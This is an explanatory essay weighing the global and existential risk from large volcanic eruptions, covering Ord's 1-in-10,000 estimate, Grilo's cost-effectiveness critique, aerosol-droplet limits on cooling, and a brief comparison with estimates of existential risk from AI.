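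One analysis that Cassidy has discussed concludes that after a magnitude-7 eruption, rationing, moving crops and giving animal feed to people would in theory be enough to feed everyone. Cassidy accepts the logic if countries cooperate and trade continues, but asks who could afford the food once prices rose. If he is right, an agreement not to ban exports could save more lives than a new technology, at much lower cost. But it would be hard to get governments to keep to it when their own voters were short of food.

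Countering the aerosol is much more speculative. Cassidy, Sandberg and Mani examined this and other interventions in *The Ethics of Volcano Geoengineering* (2023), and Cassidy says they thought research into removing aerosol from the stratosphere might be the most fruitful. Such a method would have to be ready before an eruption, because the aerosol is short-lived. The right dose would also be hard to choose while models differ by a factor of two on how much light a known amount of sulphur would block.

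Manipulating the magma to prevent or weaken an eruption is the riskiest idea. Denkenberger and Blair (2018), in *Interventions that may prevent or mollify supervolcanic eruptions*, considered ways to do this, but an intervention that only delayed an eruption could make it more intense when it came. Cassidy agrees that trying it would be too risky until volcanologists can model how magma would respond, and for now he favours laboratory work and computer models. Denkenberger considers preparing resilient foods safer and more cost-effective.

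### The $5,000 test

In 2024, Vasco Grilo, a writer in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find where money does the most good, objected to funding this work. He agreed that the world as a whole should care about volcanoes, but argued that donors who want to save as many lives as possible should compare volcano projects with the best global health charities, which save a life for about $5,000.

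Grilo guessed that Tambora killed about 213,000 people, including distant deaths, or 0.02 per cent of the world's population. The same share today would be 1.6 million people, or about 2,600 deaths a year averaged over a 625-year return period. At $5,000 a life, preventing all these deaths would be worth $13 million a year, so Cassidy's tens of millions would fail the test even if the measures worked perfectly. Grilo also expected the death rate to be lower now because the world is richer.

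Cassidy replied that a risk to the lives and livelihoods of billions, with a 1 in 6 chance per century, deserves action whatever its effect on extinction risk. He conceded that if the world responded well, a Tambora-sized eruption might do little more than raise prices and kill people in poorer countries. But he doubted the world would respond well, since an eruption could coincide with a war or a breakdown in trade. As an example of harm from a smaller eruption, he blamed one in 1982 for the drought behind Ethiopia's famine of 1983–85, which killed about half a million people. War and government policy also contributed to that famine, so it is better evidence for his point about disasters combining than for the harm an eruption does by itself.

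Cassidy gave no estimate of the cost per life saved, and called putting numbers on such uncertain factors "deeply unscientific". This is a weak answer to a donor who has to choose between projects, and his own figure of a billion dollars a year also puts a number on uncertain factors. Yet Grilo's conclusion depends heavily on the death toll. If a magnitude-7 eruption killed 100 million people, measures that saved a tenth of them would be worth $80 million a year by Grilo's standard. Cassidy knows of only one academic study of food losses from such an eruption. It estimates that 1 to 3 billion people would go without food for a year, which he thinks is probably too high. The disagreement is therefore mostly about famine, and better research could narrow it.

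### After the article

Cassidy and Mani won support for a project to measure the global risk from large eruptions in a competition run by Clearer Thinking. The money was to come from the foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed before paying. Cassidy later wrote that other funders in effective altruism had shown no interest. He then co-founded the Global Volcano Risk Alliance, which he describes as the first charity of its kind and which is looking for donors and partner organisations. The charity is devoted to the problem, but it is far from the coordinated international programme that he and Mani called for. Cassidy has also said that he is trying to work out how many people a magnitude-7 eruption would leave without food.

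## What does the argument change about Ord's 1 in 10,000 and the comparison with man-made risks?

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance that a supervolcano causes an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 10,000, about 100 times his figure for asteroids and comets. Cassidy read the book, and in 2021, a year before the Nature article, he and Mani posted an essay online on why the volcanic risk might be higher than people like Ord assumed. Ord replied to the essay.

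Ord's 1 in 10,000 is a judgement, not the output of a model. According to *Summary of The Precipice*, he starts with a first impression of a risk's size and then adjusts it to fit the scientific evidence. The main danger from a super-eruption is famine. The world holds about six months of food, so billions of people could starve and civilisation could collapse. Ord later explained that, for several risks including this one, he assumed that civilisation is about ten times as likely to collapse as humanity is to go extinct directly, and that civilisation recovers from nine collapses in ten. Extinction and unrecovered collapse therefore contribute equally to the total. He intended the figure to give the right order of magnitude, not a precise probability.

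Ord's book and Cassidy and Mani's article both contain a 1 in 6, but the match is a coincidence. Ord's figure is the total existential risk this century from all causes, as reported in the headline of AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). Cassidy and Mani's is the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or above, which nearly everyone alive would survive.

### Splitting the risk into parts

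In his reply, Ord told Cassidy and Mani that the supervolcano section of his book contained a numerical mistake, which he explains on the book's errata page. He also suggested a way to estimate the risk from scratch. Since direct extinction "appears particularly difficult", he wrote, most of the question is whether an eruption would cause civilisation to collapse and whether people would recover:

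existential risk = chance of eruption × chance of collapse × chance of no recovery

According to the rock record, super-eruptions happen about once every 17,000 years, which is a 0.59 per cent chance per century. For Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century to be right, about 1.7 per cent of super-eruptions would have to end in existential catastrophe. Because the return period is uncertain, that share could be anywhere from 0.5 to 4.8 per cent.

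Under Ord's working assumption, 8.5 per cent of super-eruptions would cause a collapse and 0.85 per cent, about 1 in 120, would kill everyone. The extinction figure looks high, given that he considers extinction particularly difficult to cause.

The chance of recovery also matters a lot. If civilisation recovered from only half of all collapses, the same assumptions would give an existential risk of 3 in 10,000. Ord thinks rebuilding would be easier the second time. A commenter disagreed, arguing that old blueprints only help people get back to where they were, while each civilisation uses up fossil fuels and phosphate rock that the next one would need. No existing evidence can settle this, because no global civilisation has ever collapsed.

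The ice cores barely change the estimated chance of a super-eruption. Using their return period of 14,000 years would raise Ord's figure from 1 to 1.2 in 10,000, which still rounds to 1. A large change could come only from magnitude-7 eruptions, and only if they can also lead to existential catastrophe. If 1 in 1,000 of them did, they would add about 1.7 in 10,000, more than Ord's whole estimate. At the lower eruption rate from the rock record, they would add 0.8 in 10,000.

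The historical record can't show whether 1 in 1,000 is reasonable. None of the 26 eruptions that Sigl ranks above Tambora for sulphur ended civilisation everywhere, but that only rules out a chance above about 11 per cent per eruption.

Cassidy and Mani's best evidence is a comparison with nuclear war. They cite a model in which a limited war between India and Pakistan cools the world by 1.8°C for five years and cuts global crop production by 11 per cent, with losses of 20 to 50 per cent north of 30°N. They consider that much cooling typical of an eruption like Rinjani's in 1257. But volcanic aerosol clears in less than five years, and an 11 per cent loss would mean a terrible famine rather than the end of civilisation. So the comparison supports their claim that magnitude-7 eruptions are a global catastrophic risk much better than it supports a 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe.

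Cassidy and Mani offered no replacement for Ord's figure. They wrote that they eventually aimed to produce an estimate, but that researchers first need to understand how an eruption could lead to collapse.

### What 200,000 years of survival can show

Ord thinks natural risks are low mainly because humanity has survived 2,000 centuries of them. He told AlterNet that the risk could not be 1 per cent per century, because humanity would almost certainly not have lasted this long. At that rate, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries is 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion.

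In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used how long humans have survived to set upper limits on the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes together. The risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, because at any higher risk humans would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long. It is probably below 1 in 87,000, a level at which that chance would have been about one in ten. This method could make the risk look too low because only a species that survived can use it, but they found that correcting for this changes little.

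The argument from survival works well against a risk of 1 per cent per century but hardly at all against 1 in 10,000. Humanity would survive 2,000 centuries of a 1 in 10,000 risk about 82 per cent of the time, so we would expect to have survived whether Ord is right or the true risk is far smaller. Even the limit of 1 in 87,000 per year, converted to a risk per century, is 11 times his volcanic figure. Counting eruptions leads to the same conclusion. At one every 17,000 years, people have lived through about 12 super-eruptions, which rules out only an extinction risk above roughly 22 per cent per eruption.

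It is easy to mix up years and centuries here. Halstead argues in the essay *Pangea* that if Ord's figure were right, humans would already have had to survive such a catastrophe several times. Halstead first gave the number as 20 and later as two, and the essay now carries a note that the figures are wrong. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per century gives an expected 0.2 catastrophes over 2,000 centuries.

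### Has the risk changed?

Cassidy and Mani made two objections to relying on the past. One is that global warming may make volcanic cooling worse. Warming speeds up the circulation that carries stratospheric air from the tropics towards the poles, so aerosol from a tropical eruption would spread faster. They say this could deepen the cooling by 30 per cent. Changes in ocean layering and surface winds could bring the increase to 60 per cent, the figure they later warned of. They estimate that an eruption like Rinjani's, which they say cooled the globe by 2.5°C, would now cool it by about 4°C.

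The starting figure is rather high. Tree rings suggest that northern summers after Rinjani were only about 1.2°C colder, and a 60 per cent increase would make that 1.9°C. Still, if warming does have this effect, humanity's survival of past eruptions is weaker evidence that it would survive future ones.

Their other objection is that no super-eruption has happened since civilisation began about 10,000 years ago. Bands of hunter-gatherers survived the last one, at Taupo, but they didn't depend on a grain trade. This is the better objection, because Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent collapse, and we can't infer from the survival of the species whether a civilisation would collapse. The 10,000 years without a super-eruption are not reassuring either, because with a return period of 17,000 years, a quiet spell that long was more likely than not.

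Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, makes the point more generally. A disaster depends on the hazard, on who is exposed to it and on how vulnerable they are. Volcanoes have probably changed little in 200,000 years, but exposure and vulnerability have changed enormously, so calling the risk "natural" is misleading. A solar storm like the one in 1859 would have harmed almost nobody for most of human history but could damage power grids and satellites today, so humanity's survival before electricity doesn't show how dangerous such a storm would be now.

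How much this matters depends on how bad a collapse would be in the long run compared with extinction. If people nearly always recover, a collapse does little lasting harm, and the evidence from deep history still covers most of what longtermists care about. If they often don't recover, that evidence is largely irrelevant. Baum leaves the question open and adds that nobody has studied how large an eruption would have to be to cause a collapse.

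This is a strong criticism of using the survival argument to dismiss volcanoes, but a weaker one of Ord's 1 in 10,000, which already attributes half the risk to collapse. Modern societies have fragile supply chains, but they also have weather forecasts, fertiliser and far more wealth than past societies, which could help them cope.

### How much could a super-eruption cool the world?

The best evidence that Ord's figure is too high comes from research on the size of aerosol droplets. In *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions?*, McGraw and colleagues (2024) argue that the largest eruptions may cool the planet by no more than about 1.5°C, however much sulphur they release.

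More sulphur makes larger droplets, and a tonne of large droplets reflects less light than a tonne of small ones. This is because a droplet's mass grows with the cube of its radius, but the area that blocks sunlight grows only with the square. Large droplets also fall out of the air sooner. In McGraw and colleagues' model, the radius grows with about the fourth root of the sulphur injected, so ten times as much sulphur gives less than six times the reflecting area.

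They simulated super-eruptions with a range of droplet sizes, and the results ranged from extreme cooling to widespread warming. Droplet size also explained most of the disagreement among earlier studies. Their model could not reproduce those studies' temperatures from the amount of sulphur alone, but it matched them closely when they added each study's droplet size.

They then estimated droplet sizes for Pinatubo and Rinjani and extended the trend to larger eruptions in four ways. The best guess gave a maximum cooling of 1°C. Smaller droplets for both eruptions gave 1.5°C, which is the limit they state in their summary. The most pessimistic trend, which combined large droplets for Pinatubo with small ones for Rinjani, gave 5°C for an eruption with as much sulphur as Toba.

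Cassidy doubts the 1.5°C limit because volcanologists understand droplet size poorly even for small eruptions, and a super-eruption could last for years with pauses, which would affect how droplets grow. He also points out that tree rings record cooling of more than 1.5°C after an eruption around 540 CE. But the rings mostly reflect northern summers, when land cools more than the global average, so they don't contradict a global limit of 1.5°C. A climate scientist Cassidy consulted was wary of the exact number but said that models had shown for about 15 years that droplet growth would strongly limit the cooling. The finding that droplet growth limits cooling therefore seems more reliable than the 1.5°C figure.

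If McGraw and colleagues are roughly right, a super-eruption is not much worse for the climate than Rinjani was. This fits Cassidy and Mani's view that sulphur matters more than magnitude, and that Toba and Rinjani may have released similar amounts of it. But it also means that most of the climate risk comes from magnitude-7 eruptions, which humanity has survived many times. This supports Cassidy and Mani's argument in Nature that the world is underprepared, but it makes an existential risk as high as 1 in 10,000 harder to justify.

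Halstead's essay gives another reason to lower the estimate, though not a strong one. It concerns floods of lava that cover whole regions and release carbon dioxide for thousands of years. When the continents formed a single landmass, Pangea, every such episode came with a major extinction. After Pangea broke up, similar eruptions did little damage, possibly because the new geography removed carbon dioxide faster. Estimates of today's risk that include the Pangean extinctions could therefore be too high. But Ord was concerned with explosive eruptions and cooling. Cassidy and Mani put the chance of a lava flood this century at about 1 in 300,000, so even if a lava flood were certain to cause extinction, the risk would be only a thirtieth of Ord's figure.

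### One in 300 billion

Grilo used McGraw and colleagues' results to estimate that the yearly chance of human extinction from supervolcanoes is 3.38 × 10⁻¹⁴. Over a century that is about 1 in 300 billion, some 30 million times lower than Ord's figure. He got there in four steps:

1. The yearly chance of an eruption worse than Toba is 1 in 74,002, because 74,000 years have passed since the last one.
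2. The chance that droplets are even smaller than in the most pessimistic trend is 0.25 per cent. Grilo gave each of the trend's two assumptions a 5 per cent chance of being too optimistic and multiplied them.
3. Together these give a yearly chance of 3.38 × 10⁻⁸ that an eruption cools the world by at least 5°C.
4. If that happens, the chance of extinction is one in a million.

The last step is the weakest. Grilo chose one in a million because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, but that is a species' chance of dying out in an average year, not people's chance of dying out when the world suddenly becomes as cold as in the last ice age. He did check the food supply, and found there would be just enough if people shared food equally, ate what they now feed to animals and wasted nothing at home, which would be hard to achieve in a global crisis.

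Grilo's estimate also leaves almost no room for the model to be wrong, as other commenters told him. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysis misses something important, and that if it does, 1 in 1,000 eruptions worse than Toba would cause extinction. That possibility alone would make the yearly risk about 4,000 times Grilo's estimate. His conclusion that direct extinction is very unlikely could still hold, but his figure would be far too low.

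The two estimates also cover different outcomes. Grilo's covers near-term extinction, while Ord's includes permanent collapse as well. Grilo thinks this makes little difference because recovery from a collapse is extremely likely. He even doubts that extinction by volcano would be an existential catastrophe, since another intelligent species would probably evolve in the billion years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes human extinction, regardless of what evolves afterwards.

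### Eruptions that make other disasters likelier

Cassidy agreed with Grilo that the risk of extinction from eruptions alone is "extremely extremely low". He thinks eruptions matter as an existential risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe from other causes more likely. For example, hunger and mass migration after an eruption could lead to war, and a weakened world might fail to contain a pandemic that it could otherwise have survived. He criticised Ord for judging each risk in isolation.

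Grilo answered that *The Precipice* has a section on risk factors. It does, but Ord has said he left such effects out of his figures for individual risks, so Cassidy is right about the number. Grilo's main answer was that a catastrophe that needs several things to go wrong is less likely than one that needs a single failure. For example, a super-eruption together with a nuclear war is less likely than either alone. Cassidy replied that disasters have combined in this way throughout history.

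Both are right, but Grilo's point doesn't settle the matter. What counts is how much an eruption changes the chance of the other disaster:

added risk = chance of eruption × (existential risk with an eruption − existential risk without one)

An eruption can add a lot of risk even if it does little harm by itself. Cassidy and Mani said it could worsen environmental damage, pandemics and nuclear war. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord restated his figures as 1 in 30 for pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war, a total of about 3.5 per cent. If a magnitude-7 eruption raised all of these by a twentieth, the added risk, allowing for the chance of such an eruption, would be about 3 in 10,000, three times Ord's figure for supervolcanoes. Most of that increase would come from pandemics. If an eruption affected only the risk of nuclear war, doubling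 that risk would add about 1.7 in 10,000.

Nobody has measured these effects, and the figure of a twentieth is only an illustration. But this is the most plausible way for Cassidy and Mani's 1 in 6 estimate to matter for existential risk, because the eruption would not have to destroy civilisation on its own.

### Next to AI

Ord puts the existential risk this century from AI that does not share human goals at 1 in 10, a thousand times his figure for supervolcanoes. None of the adjustments raises the supervolcano figure to that level.

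| Assumption | Volcanic risk this century | AI risk (1 in 10) is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's estimate | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Ord, plus magnitude-7 eruptions at 1 in 1,000 each | 2.7 in 10,000 | 370 |
| Ord, with recovery from only half of collapses | 3 in 10,000 | 330 |
| Ord, plus a twentieth more risk from pandemics, climate and nuclear war | 4 in 10,000 | 250 |
| Ten times Ord's estimate | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |

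In his 2024 talk, Ord gave no new numbers for the man-made risks. He said that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed, but that none had "moved that far". He did not discuss volcanoes.

The ranking depends heavily on the 1 in 10 for AI, which is at least as much a personal judgement as the volcanic figure. Some researchers now give much higher figures. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up such numbers and quotes a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic who puts the chance above 10 per cent. Someone who thought the AI risk was 1 in 1,000 and the volcanic risk ten times Ord's figure would rank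 the two equally. Both would be large changes, and the evidence on volcanoes gives no reason to lower the AI figure.

As with asteroids, the best use of money depends on how much it would reduce each risk, as well as on how large the risk is. On Ord's figures, removing 1 per cent of the volcanic risk does as much good as removing 0.001 per cent of the AI risk. A volcanologist who could do the first but doesn't know how to do the second would therefore do more good by working on volcanoes.
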